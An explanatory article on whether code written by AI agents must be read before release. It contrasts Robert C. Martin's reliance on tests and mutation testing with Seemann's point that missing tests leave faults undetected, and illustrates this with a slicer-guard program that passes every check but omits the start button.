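In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, author of the programming guide *Clean Code*, said his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents". He considered this the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead he subjected their code to unit tests, quality metrics, test coverage measurements, mutation testing and other checks, and had very high confidence in the result. According to *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026), Martin has since retreated somewhat from this approach.

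Seemann, also a programmer, first wondered how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then conceded that reading code was never foolproof, and he sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by language models, which would only have to do better than people. The Volvo experiments offer evidence that reading is fallible, since the researchers published a speed requirement given in m/s2, a unit of acceleration, apparently without noticing the error.

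The case for reading rests on something else Seemann points out, which is that the most common mistake in testing is the test nobody writes. It leaves the program underspecified, and the programmer may never realise it. More automation doesn't solve this. Mutation testing, for example, makes small changes to a program and checks that at least one test then fails. Here is the faulty slicer program again, with one test for each requirement:

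`motor := NOT open;`

| Version | Guard open: motor must be off | Guard shut, start pressed: motor must be on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes | Passes |
| Changed to `open` | Fails | Fails |
| Changed to `TRUE` | Fails | Passes |
| Changed to `FALSE` | Passes | Fails |

The tests run the whole program and detect all three changes, so they score 100% on coverage and mutation testing, but the blade still starts when somebody shuts the guard. An engineer who read the line would probably notice that it omits the start button.

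Watching the machine would also expose that fault, and may suit people who know the plant but not the programming language. But the code for small safety functions is quick to read. An engineer could read Scania's steering-fluid program in about an hour. Martin's argument about speed is stronger for large programs that can do little harm.

Seemann expects courts to look for a responsible person however the code was produced. He imagines a judge telling a developer that a language model can't go to prison, but whoever approved the release can. This kind of personal guilt is separate from liability under the product directive, which makes the firm pay for a defective product whether or not anyone read the code. Under the directive, reading the code helps the firm only by preventing defects.
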